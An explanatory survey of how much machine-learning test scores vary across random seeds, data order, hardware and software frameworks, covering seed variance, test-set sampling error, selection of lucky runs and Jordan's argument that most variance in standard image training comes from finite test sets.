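# How much model accuracy varies with random seeds, data order and software framework

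## What a random seed controls and how variation between runs is measured

Most machine learning models are trained by a procedure that makes random choices, so training the same model twice on the same data with the same settings usually produces slightly different models with different test scores. This matters because researchers judge new methods largely by comparing scores. Suppose a new method beats an old one by half a percentage point, scoring 80.5% rather than 80%. If retraining the old method can change its score by as much, the comparison is weak evidence that the new method is better.

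### Training by small random batches

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A program first gives the weights random values, so the network's answers start out no better than guesses. The program then takes a small batch of training examples, compares the network's answers with the correct ones, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with one batch after another. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and one training from start to finish is a run.

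Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks trained in batches of 500 for up to 64 epochs, which makes 100 batches per epoch and up to 6,400 successive adjustments to the weights. Each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one produced. A batch of 500 photographs gives only a rough estimate of the direction that all 50,000 would give, so the path of the weights depends on which photographs share a batch and when that batch comes up.

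### What the seed fixes

Computers draw their random choices from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed produces the same sequence, so the program makes the same choices. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main places where training uses these numbers.

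The random seed first controls initialization, the random values that the weights take before training. In fine-tuning, where training continues from an existing model, only newly added weights need random values.

Data order is the sequence in which the program feeds training examples to the model. Programs usually reshuffle the examples before every epoch. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), the purpose is to remove the effect of data order on the output. Shuffling removes any pattern in the dataset's original order but replaces it with a random order that differs from seed to seed.

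The seed also controls data augmentation, which alters training examples at random so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. Jordan's program flipped photographs, shifted them by a couple of pixels and blanked out small squares. Dropout also depends on the seed. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to stop the network from fitting the training examples too closely.

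One seed commonly controls initialization, data order and augmentation, so changing it changes all three at once. Jordan wrote a training program with a separate seed for each to isolate their effects. If the augmentation seed is fixed and the order seed is varied, for instance, the network trains on the same altered photographs in a different order.

"The seed" is often several seeds, and when a paper reports only "seed 42", some of them may not have been fixed. The *Reproducibility* page of the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, gives separate commands for seeding PyTorch, Python and the numerical package NumPy, and further instructions for the processes that load data. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained each model 100 times and seeded all three generators identically at the start of every run.

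A framework is the software library in which a researcher writes and trains a model. The general frameworks are PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The word also covers reinforcement learning libraries, which build on a general framework and supply ready-made algorithms for training an agent by trial and error. A "framework comparison" can therefore compare the same model in PyTorch and TensorFlow, or algorithms with the same name from two reinforcement learning libraries. In both cases, the two versions may differ in more than their arithmetic. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, describe a case in which the documentation for Keras, a library associated with TensorFlow, was wrong about how Keras initialized certain layers, so the results did not carry over to PyTorch.

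### Why the same seed can give a different result

Computers hold most fractions only approximately. Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits, and 0.1 has no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. As Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* shows, the machine stores a number very slightly above 0.1 instead. Each addition then rounds its result to the nearest number that the format can hold, and this makes the order of additions matter. A worked example appears in the discussion below the blog post *Floating point addition is not associative*:

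- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The discrepancy starts with 0.1 + 0.2. The sum of the two stored values lies exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, which print as 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004. The sum rounds to the second number because that number's last binary digit is even, as *why does 0.1 plus 0.2 equal 0.30000000000000004* (2023) shows. In the other grouping, 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.5 without this rounding error.

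An error in the sixteenth digit is tiny, but neural networks usually run in less precise number formats. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that modern NVIDIA chips typically perform nominally 32-bit multiplications in a format that rounds each input to a 10-bit significand (the digits that carry a number's precision). Neural networks also compute long sums in every layer at every step.

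Parallel hardware changes the order of these sums. A conventional processor adds a list from one end to the other. A GPU, the kind of chip used for most training, may split the list among thousands of parallel lanes and then combine the partial sums in a pattern specific to the hardware (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). If lanes add to a shared total as they finish, the order can change between two runs on the same machine. Runs can also differ because NVIDIA's library of neural network routines can time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest. Since timings fluctuate, it may keep a different version the next time.

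Frameworks offer a deterministic mode that prevents such behaviour. Summers and Dinneen report that switching it on in NVIDIA's library reduces speed by roughly 15%. They also point out that this source of randomness has no seed, so a researcher can turn it off but cannot replay it.

A fixed seed can guarantee identical results only on one machine and in one software environment. Donaghy and colleagues, who built a language model whose every training step outsiders can recompute, distinguish determinism (the same result each time on the same machine) from reproducibility (the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware). A conventional processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. With ordinary data-loading software, the batch order also changes with the number of devices that share the work. Someone who reruns published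 code on a different cluster may therefore get a new initialization and a new data order even with the same seed.

Seed variance is the variation in score between runs that differ only in their random seeds. Implementation noise is the variation that remains when every seed is fixed, caused by parallel execution, rounding and library behaviour. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, found that implementation noise disappeared when they removed all randomness from training on a conventional processor but persisted on specialised chips.

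### Standard deviation and range

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a run's score from the average over runs. For scores x₁ to xₙ with average x̄, the usual estimate is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ].

The range is the best score minus the worst. If five runs score 94.2, 94.3, 94.4, 94.5 and 94.6%, their average is 94.4%, their standard deviation is 0.16 points and their range is 0.4 points.

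Ranges are more eye-catching than standard deviations because they are larger, but they depend on the number of runs. As runs are added, the standard deviation settles towards a fixed value, while the range can grow but never shrink, since each new run is another chance of an extreme score. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected range can be calculated. For two runs it is 2/√π, or about 1.1, standard deviations. The table gives the expected range for two runs and for three larger numbers of runs, along with its size in points when the standard deviation is 0.15 points, as Jordan measured for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

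| Number of runs | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected range if the standard deviation is 0.15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.17 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.35 points |
| 16 | 3.5 | 0.53 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.75 points |

Across 60,000 runs in Jordan's experiment, the most accurate network beat the least accurate by 1.4 points, more than nine times the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.15 points. A reader who saw only the 1.4-point range would badly overestimate the difference between two ordinary runs.

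The conversion between standard deviation and range works well on real image classifiers. In Coakley and Gundersen's 28 image experiments, each with 100 seeds, the range averages 5.2 standard deviations and varies from 4.4 to 6.4. For example, a small network on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.22 points and a range of 1.18 points.

Dividing a published range by the factor in the table gives a less reliable estimate of the standard deviation when a few runs go badly wrong. Coakley and Gundersen also trained forecasting models, and 59 of those 94 sets of scores departed detectably from a normal distribution, compared with 12 of the 28 for images. In one forecasting experiment the range was almost ten standard deviations, about twice what 100 normally distributed scores would give. A single failed run can widen the range this much. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and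 others in which 16 identical trainings reached accuracies from 9% to 99%, but almost nothing can be inferred from that range about the other 14 runs. The estimate is fair only if the number of runs is known and none of them collapsed.

### Three uncertainties in one score

The training run, the choice of test examples and the evaluation itself all add uncertainty to a test score. Papers often report error bars for only one of these sources without specifying which.

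Researchers measure variation between training runs by retraining the model with new seeds and scoring every version on the same test set. Jordan's 0.15 points is a measure of this variation.

Test-set sampling error arises because test sets are finite, so the same trained model can score differently on different ones. For a model with accuracy p and n independent test examples, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.4% of 10,000 photographs correctly, this is about 0.23 percentage points. More test examples reduce this error, but more training runs do not. Fresh samples are rarely available, so *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) recommends repeatedly dividing the existing data at random into training and test sets.

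When retrained networks score differently on one fixed test set, some may be better models, or they may just have been lucky with those particular examples. Distribution-wise variance is the variance between runs in accuracy on the whole population from which the test set came, so it excludes that luck. Researchers have to estimate it because they can't observe accuracy on the whole population directly.

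Variation between repeated evaluations is measured by running one trained model on the same test set several times. A simple image classifier normally gives the same answers each time. A language model that picks its words at random does not. Even one that always picks the likeliest word can give different answers, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied words it picks, and that changes the text that follows. Repeating an evaluation on a single device usually reproduces the arithmetic exactly, but two types of GPU may add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Repeated evaluations of one model do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

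Some researchers think seed variance is large enough that many published improvements, especially those based on one run per method, could be luck. Others, including Jordan in the case of standard image training, argue that most of this variance is an artefact of finite test sets and that models trained with different seeds are nearly equal in quality. Researchers also disagree about whether reported accuracy gaps between frameworks come from the frameworks themselves or from uncontrolled differences in seeds, hardware and default settings.

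## The case that seed variance undermines many reported improvements

Researchers often compare a new method with an older one after a single run of each. If each method's score has a standard deviation of s between seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, because both runs contribute noise. Jordan measured a standard deviation of 0.15 points on CIFAR-10, which gives 0.21 points for the difference. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least 0.3 points about one time in six, and by at least 0.4 points about one time in twenty. How much this matters depends on the spread on real tasks and the size of the improvements researchers report.

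### How far scores move between seeds

Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs. Of these experiments, 28 were on image classification and 158 were on time-series forecasting, which predicts later values in a series, such as road traffic, from earlier ones. They kept the data, settings, software and type of hardware fixed and switched on deterministic mode, so only the seed could change the score.

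The table shows five of their image results. ResNets are a standard family of image networks, numbered by how many layers they have. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which applies the design behind modern language models to images.

| Network | Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Range over 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 0.17 points | 1.03 points |
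| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 points | 3.19 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 1.41 points | 6.58 points |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 points | 9.02 points |
| ViT-B, pretrained | Oxford Flowers | 99.56% | 0.18 points | 0.88 points |

The standard deviations differ by a factor of ten, partly because the test sets differ in size. The flower networks had only 1,020 test photographs, so each photograph counts for about ten times as much as a CIFAR photograph. The pretrained transformer varied little on the same flowers, but it made only four or five errors on average and so had little room to vary.

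Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found a similarly small spread on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Over 50 seeds, the accuracies of three pretrained networks had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.11 points and ranges of 0.37 to 0.46 points. All runs of a given network started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the new final layer and the make-up of the batches, so training from scratch would probably give a wider spread.

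Noise of this size can hide real improvements as well as create false ones. In Coakley and Gundersen's CIFAR-10 results, the larger of two vision transformers averaged 78.64% accuracy and the smaller 78.16%. With 100 runs of each, the larger one is almost certainly better on this test set. But given their standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.27 points, a researcher who trained each network once would find the smaller one ahead about one time in eight.

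Forecasting models differ from one another even more. The next table shows the mean absolute error of forecasts for the next 96 hours, on a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. This is the average gap between the forecast and the actual value, so lower is better.

| Forecasting model | Average error | Standard deviation | Range over 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.3921 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
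| NLinear | 0.3952 | 0.0040 | 0.0269 |
| iTransformer | 0.4049 | 0.0009 | 0.0040 |
| Autoformer | 0.4576 | 0.0141 | 0.0644 |

Autoformer's standard deviation is about 18 times TSMixer's, but its error is so much higher that it would finish last in almost any single-run comparison. NLinear's rank is less certain because it trails TSMixer by less than its own standard deviation. Five of its 100 runs were also unusually bad, and one such run could make it look worse than iTransformer.

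### Lopsided distributions and bad outliers

Coakley and Gundersen also graded how far each set of scores departed from a normal distribution, and 37 of the 39 substantial departures were in forecasting. After they corrected for the number of tests, only forecasting still showed evidence that scores were usually not normally distributed.

Scores usually had a longer tail on the bad side. A run counted as an outlier if its score fell more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores. Among models trained from scratch, forecasting produced 2.83 bad outliers and 0.36 good ones per 100 runs, while image classification produced 1.0 bad and 0.86 good. Someone who reruns a published forecasting model is therefore much more likely to get a surprisingly bad result than a surprisingly good one.

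Coakley and Gundersen describe this as a serious risk in high-stakes uses, but they count outliers relative to each model's own spread. On one dataset, NLinear had 14 bad outliers although its best and worst runs differed by only 0.0023, about half a percent of its average error, which few users would notice. On another, it had 11 bad outliers and a range of 0.0608, about 14% of its average error, which could matter a great deal. The threefold excess is good evidence that the distributions have different shapes, but it doesn't measure how much harm a bad run would do.

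Models with better average accuracy are not reliably more stable either. For images, Coakley and Gundersen found no significant correlation between average error and range after correction. ResNet56 beat the smaller ResNet20 by 0.86 points on CIFAR-10 but varied almost three times as much. In forecasting, more accurate models tended to be more stable, but the correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in range. The number of weights was no better as a general guide to stability.

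The length of training had a clearer effect. ResNet20's range on CIFAR-10 was 11 points after 10 epochs and 1.2 points after 200, so short runs used to screen ideas are much noisier than the final results suggest. Autoformer's range, by contrast, tripled between the first and tenth epochs as its average error rose, which suggests that stopping at the best epoch would have removed much of the variation.

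### Published rankings that changed

Seed variance is a problem when it is as large as the gaps between published results. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) compared the two for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. Systems are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the true names that it finds. Lample and others had published a system with an F1 of 90.94%. Ma and Hovy then published one with 91.21% and concluded that theirs was significantly better.

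Reimers and Gurevych reran both programs, changing only the seed.

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% | 0.24 points |
| Lample and others | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% | 0.18 points |

The reruns reversed the published order of the two systems. With a standard deviation of 0.24 points, two runs of the Ma and Hovy system would differ by more than the published gap of 0.27 points over 40% of the time. None of that system's 86 reruns reached its published score of 91.21%. A lucky seed could explain this, but so could a difference in software or settings between the original experiment and the reruns.

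The new ranking is better supported than the old one, but the medians are only 0.17 points apart, and the Ma and Hovy system would score higher in more than a quarter of single-run comparisons. The two systems differ mainly in how they represent the spelling of words. When Reimers and Gurevych varied that component within one program, they found no significant difference on name recognition. A reader of the original papers could easily have attributed a gain to a design choice that contributed little to it.

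They also sampled 1,830 random configurations for five language tasks and trained each one twice with different seeds. On name recognition, the median difference between the two runs was 0.38 points, and one pair in twenty differed by more than 1.08 points. The largest difference was on a related task, where the two runs scored 82.5% and 74.3%. Random configurations include poor ones that no one would publish, so these figures probably exaggerate the noise in carefully tuned systems, and the reruns of the two published programs are a better guide to it.

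Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues (2023), in *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*, found the same problem in forecasting. They compared two well-known models, N-BEATS and DeepAR, on an exchange-rate dataset. According to Coakley and Gundersen's account, one model's scores varied more between seeds than the two models differed from each other, so the choice of seed could matter more than the choice of model. Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues aim their advice at comparisons with small absolute differences, where they found that researchers can easily draw wrong conclusions.

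### Transformers that sometimes fail to learn

*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (Yuan and Zobel, 2025) reports the widest spreads. Yuan and Zobel trained four older statistical methods, such as logistic regression, and five pretrained transformers with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial phrases, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions.

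The statistical methods hardly varied, and three of them gave the same score every time to three decimal places because their training has essentially one solution once the data are fixed. The transformers varied far more. On the sentiment task, BERT averaged an F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.11, RoBERTa 0.76 with 0.18, and XLNet 0.67 with 0.21. Yuan and Zobel contrast these figures with published claims that one of these models beats another by 0.008, 0.013 or 0.017, and conclude that such claims are not valid without an analysis of seeds.

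A standard deviation of 0.2 is a different phenomenon from the small fluctuations on CIFAR-10, and failed runs probably explain much of it. Yuan and Zobel also resampled the test set for individual trained models. RoBERTa's fake-news model had an accuracy of 0.67, a precision of 0.34 and a recall of exactly 0.50, with no variation in recall across resamples. A model gets those scores when it gives every statement the same label in a two-label task. BART, another transformer, came close to this pattern on the yes-or-no questions, where the resampled model had an F1 of 0.40 and the average over 100 seeds was 0.59. If some runs learn the task and others fail, the average describes neither group, and the standard deviation mostly reflects how often training fails.

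Yuan and Zobel did not tune each transformer to its task, arguing that tuning would be reasonable only if researchers could legitimately pick a seed after seeing its results. But tuning also covers settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, and a better setting might prevent collapses with any seed. The fifth transformer, T5, had a standard deviation of only 0.02 on the yes-or-no questions, so transformers are not inherently unstable on this scale. A researcher would probably notice a collapsed run and restart it, so published scores probably vary less than these figures suggest. However, discarding failed runs without reporting them makes a method look more dependable than it is.

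### How selection adds to the noise

In practice, researchers try many variants and publish the best score, whereas the argument so far has assumed that they publish the score from a single run. Picard argues that this amounts to an unintentional search for lucky seeds, because even a useless change gives the model another random draw. Reviewers may then favour the highest scores among the more than 10,000 papers that computer vision researchers submit to major conferences each year.

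Picard trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a spread of 1.82 points. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely regard a difference of that size as significant. When Picard trained for longer with 500 seeds, the standard deviation was 0.20 points and did not shrink after average accuracy levelled off, so extra training would not have removed the variation.

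Picard acknowledges that the extremes are highly unrepresentative of what the network usually does, and nobody tries 10,000 variants of one model by hand. A more realistic case is a researcher who tries ten useless changes and reports the best result on the test set. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With Picard's standard deviation of 0.20 points, that creates an apparent gain of 0.31 points over a typical run of the unchanged model. This is about a sixth of the range between Picard's extremes, but enough to pass for a modest improvement.

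The usual safeguard, choosing the run that scores best on separate development data, does not necessarily help. Reimers and Gurevych found only a weak correlation (0.23) between development and test scores across runs of the Lample system. The run with the best development score (94.44%) had one of the worst test scores (90.31%), while the runner-up (94.28%) had one of the best (91.00%). A tiny change in the development scores would therefore have changed the reported result by 0.69 percentage points.

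### One algorithm that looks like two

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the agent's own actions determine the data it learns from. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The settings were identical and only the seeds differed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like the work of different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike.)

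Five runs was a respectable number at the time. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that averaged fewer than five, and others that reported only the best few runs of a larger set. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and their figure presents only one of them, so it shows that averages over five seeds can mislead badly but not how often they do.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) estimated how often a test finds a difference between identical algorithms. It first repeated the same-code comparison with another algorithm, DDPG. Two groups of five runs, differing only in their seeds, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the customary threshold of 0.05. The paper then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 DDPG runs and counted how often a test declared them different. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was slightly above the intended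 5% for Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, and about 10% for a test based on resampling the scores.

A suitable test on five seeds gives false alarms only slightly more often than it should, so a result as striking as Henderson and colleagues' split must be uncommon. A bigger problem with using five seeds is missing real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1), and they calculated that it had a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size they had observed. With ten seeds each, the better variant averaged 5,323 points of reward against 3,690, an improvement of more than 40%, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

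### Which improvements survive

Seed variance does not cast doubt on every published gain. Reimers and Gurevych, whose experiments overturned the ranking of two name recognisers, also confirmed an improvement from changing a network's final layer. They compared a softmax layer, which labels each word separately, with a conditional random field (CRF), which takes neighbouring labels into account. The CRF scored higher in 210 of 232 random configurations for name recognition, with a median advantage of 0.66 points, a result too consistent to come from a lucky seed. Event detection, where neighbouring labels have almost no bearing on each other, was the only task where the CRF had no advantage.

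Recent forecasting papers show the same division between large and small effects. *GNA* (2026) adds a retrieval step, which looks up similar past patterns, to an existing forecasting model. On three traffic datasets, it cut the error by 57% to 64% and had lower error than the original model with all three seeds, even though the original model's error varied by up to 20% between seeds. This is strong evidence that the whole method works on these datasets. The paper also removes components one at a time to measure what each contributes. Four of those effects were within twice the full model's standard deviation between seeds, too small to separate from noise, so the evidence about some of the components is weak.

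Confirming a gap of intermediate size takes a few runs. *DeepLévy* (2026) averages errors on Bitcoin prices over five seeds and reports 0.441 for its own model and 0.468 for the better of two DeepAR variants, with standard deviations of about 0.01. The gap is nearly three times the standard deviation, so a single run of each model would usually rank them correctly, and five runs leave little doubt.

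The seed hardly matters in some comparisons. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) covers 918 experiments and finds the variation between three seeds negligible compared with the variation between models. *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026) reports standard deviations mostly below 0.001 over five seeds. These results fit Coakley and Gundersen's data, in which some forecasting models vary very little. But seed variance that is small compared with the gaps between very different designs may still exceed the gap between a good model and a slightly modified copy of it.

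Some researchers now measure seed noise once and judge all their single-run comparisons against it. *TinyCast* (2026), which presents a small forecasting model, reports three runs of the final version, with ranges of 0.0009 and 0.0022 on its two error measures. Every other difference in the paper comes from one run at seed 42. This approach takes little compute and is much better than no estimate, but three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Two of the three differed by only 0.0002 on the first measure, so those two alone would have given a range less than a quarter of the three-run value. The approach also assumes that a modified model varies no more across seeds than the original, which is risky when models trained on the same data can differ in spread as much as TSMixer and Autoformer do.

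## The case that most seed variance comes from the finite test set

Jordan argues that almost all the variation in accuracy between seeds in ordinary image training comes from some runs being luckier than others on the particular photographs in the test set. The paper's original title described variance between runs as "harmless and inevitable". Jordan supports "harmless" mainly with experiments and "inevitable" with a mathematical argument.

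### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for four lengths of time, with 60,000 runs at each length. One of the lengths was 0 epochs, so those networks still have their random initial weights.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Range over 60,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
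| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, which means over a tenth fewer errors than average. To test whether such a gain would carry over to new photographs, Jordan split the test set into odd-numbered and even-numbered photographs, 5,000 of each, and scored every network on both halves. If some networks are better in general, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

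After 4 epochs, networks that scored well on the first half of the test set also tended to score well on the second, but after 64 epochs the two scores were almost unrelated. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. If the scores follow a normal distribution, those runs were about 0.26 points above average on the first half, so more than nine-tenths of their advantage disappeared.

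### Independent errors

Jordan then checked whether networks make independent errors on individual photographs, meaning that a network's mistake on one doesn't change the probability that it gets another wrong. In one pair of test photographs, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

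If errors are independent, each photograph behaves like a biased coin that every training run tosses afresh. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong, and n the number of test examples. The variance of the test score is then

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

A photograph that all the networks get right, or all get wrong, adds nothing to this sum. A photograph that half the networks get wrong adds the most, 0.25. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, or 14.5 photographs out of 10,000. The standard deviation would be the same if each network had a 50% chance of getting each of about 840 photographs wrong and all the networks agreed on the rest.

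The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, so independent errors explain nearly all of it. The test-set sampling error of 0.23 points would overestimate the variance about 2.5 times, because it is calculated as if every photograph were equally hard, when most are easy for all the networks.

### From the test set to the population

The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 makes it possible to estimate how much the networks differ in quality. Call the distribution-wise variance V, and let E be the average of ε(1 − ε) over the whole population of photographs. Jordan proves that the variance on a random test set of n examples is, on average,

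(1 − 1/n) × V + (1/n) × E.

The proof starts with the test score, which is an average of n right-or-wrong results. Its variance combines the variance of each result with the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two results tend to be right or wrong together. If some networks are better than others in general, they tend to do better on both results in a pair, and the average covariance over random pairs equals V. The E term is the coin-tossing noise, which shrinks as the test set grows.

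V can't be larger than E, because averaging over examples never increases variance. It follows that test-set variance overestimates distribution-wise variance on average. Subtracting the coin-tossing noise corrects for this:

estimate of V = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

The rounded figures give 0.149² − 0.145² ≈ 0.0012, whose square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded data give a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.033 points. Two randomly chosen runs would typically differ by less than 0.04 points on the population, or about four photographs in every 10,000. Only about a twentieth of the variance on the test set reflects differences in quality between runs.

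Few laboratories could repeat this measurement, because it depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers and so requires many runs. With 100 runs, the observed standard deviation would be uncertain by about 0.01 points, more than twice that difference. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found a standard deviation of 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points on the population. The ImageNet estimate is less precise but agrees with the CIFAR-10 result.

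Jordan replicated the finding with a much faster training program in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024). Across 10,000 runs in each of six settings, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.116 to 0.157 points on the test set and 0.018 to 0.037 points on the population. These runs lasted at most 20 epochs. The slower program had about five times as much variance on the population after a similar number of epochs, so this variance seems to depend on how close training comes to convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement, rather than on the number of epochs.

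### Why calibrated networks vary

The mathematical argument relies on class-wise calibration, which means that the disagreement among networks trained with different seeds matches the actual uncertainty about the label. For example, among the photographs that 30 to 40% of the networks classify as cats, about 30 to 40% are cats. Jiang and others found in 2021 that this property holds approximately for neural networks.

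With two classes, this property fixes the amount of noise. Let q be the share of networks that label a given photograph positive:

1. Among photographs with that share, calibration means that a fraction q really are positive.
2. A network is wrong if it answers "positive" to a negative photograph, with probability q(1 − q), or "negative" to a positive one, with probability (1 − q)q. The error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q).
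3. The variance between runs on each such photograph is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate.

If V is small enough to ignore, averaging over photographs and dividing by n gives a variance of err/2n, where err is the average error rate. A two-class model with a 5% error rate on 10,000 examples should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on the 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between these tasks.

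For k classes, Jordan proves only a lower limit of err/nk. On CIFAR-10 this is about 0.075 points, half the observed standard deviation.

Variance is inevitable only for training that is calibrated in this way. A regularised linear model has a single best solution, so it makes the same mistakes in every run, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

The 2024 experiments also show that researchers can trade calibration for stability. Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over several altered copies of each test photograph. A setting without it had an accuracy of 93.86% and a standard deviation of 0.152 points, while a setting with it had nearly the same accuracy, 94.01%, and a lower standard deviation of 0.128 points. The measured calibration error was more than twice as large with test-time augmentation, as Jordan had predicted.

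### Trainings that do produce better and worse models

Jordan's conclusion does not hold for short training. If errors were independent, the standard deviation after 4 epochs would be 0.22 points, but the observed figure was 0.56. The estimated distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.52 points, so most of the variation came from real differences between networks.

The finite-test-set explanation also fails for unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

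| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Dodge and others reported gains from fine-tuning BERT-large many times and keeping the run with the best validation score. Jordan's results support doing this for BERT-large. For BERT-base, however, the seeds in the top 15% on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data, so a run chosen this way would mostly have been lucky on the validation data.

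Instability can be hard to see in test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate on CIFAR-10 from its best value of 0.5, the test-set standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance increased fivefold.

A rougher check needs only the average accuracy, p. The independent-errors formula gives at most p(1 − p)/n, reached when every example is equally hard. If the observed variance is clearly larger, the models must differ in quality. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) reports the figures for this check on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks and on 25 BERT models with different pretraining seeds. The table adds Jordan's 64-epoch networks and five of Coakley and Gundersen's results.

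| Model | Test set | Observed standard deviation | Most that independent errors can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 points | 0.23 points |
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 points | 0.25 points |
| ViT-B, pretrained | Oxford Flowers | 0.18 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT | MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.21 points | 0.37 points |
| BERT | SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.49 points | 0.92 points |
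| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 points | 0.27 points |
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 1.36 points | 0.50 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 | 1.41 points | 0.47 points |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers | 1.78 points | 1.23 points |
| BERT | RTE (a small version of the MNLI task) | 6.09 points | 2.90 points |

The first five results are compatible with Jordan's account, but the check can't confirm it. In the other five, the finite test set can't explain all the variance, and in four of them it explains less than a quarter. Some of these models clearly learned poorly. The small network averaged only 48.7% accuracy, and its worst seed was about 8 points below the median. ResNet56 is a bigger problem for Jordan's view. It is a standard network that averaged 92% on the same photographs, yet at least four-fifths of its variance must come from real differences in quality. The finding about standard training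 therefore doesn't extend to every well-known image network.

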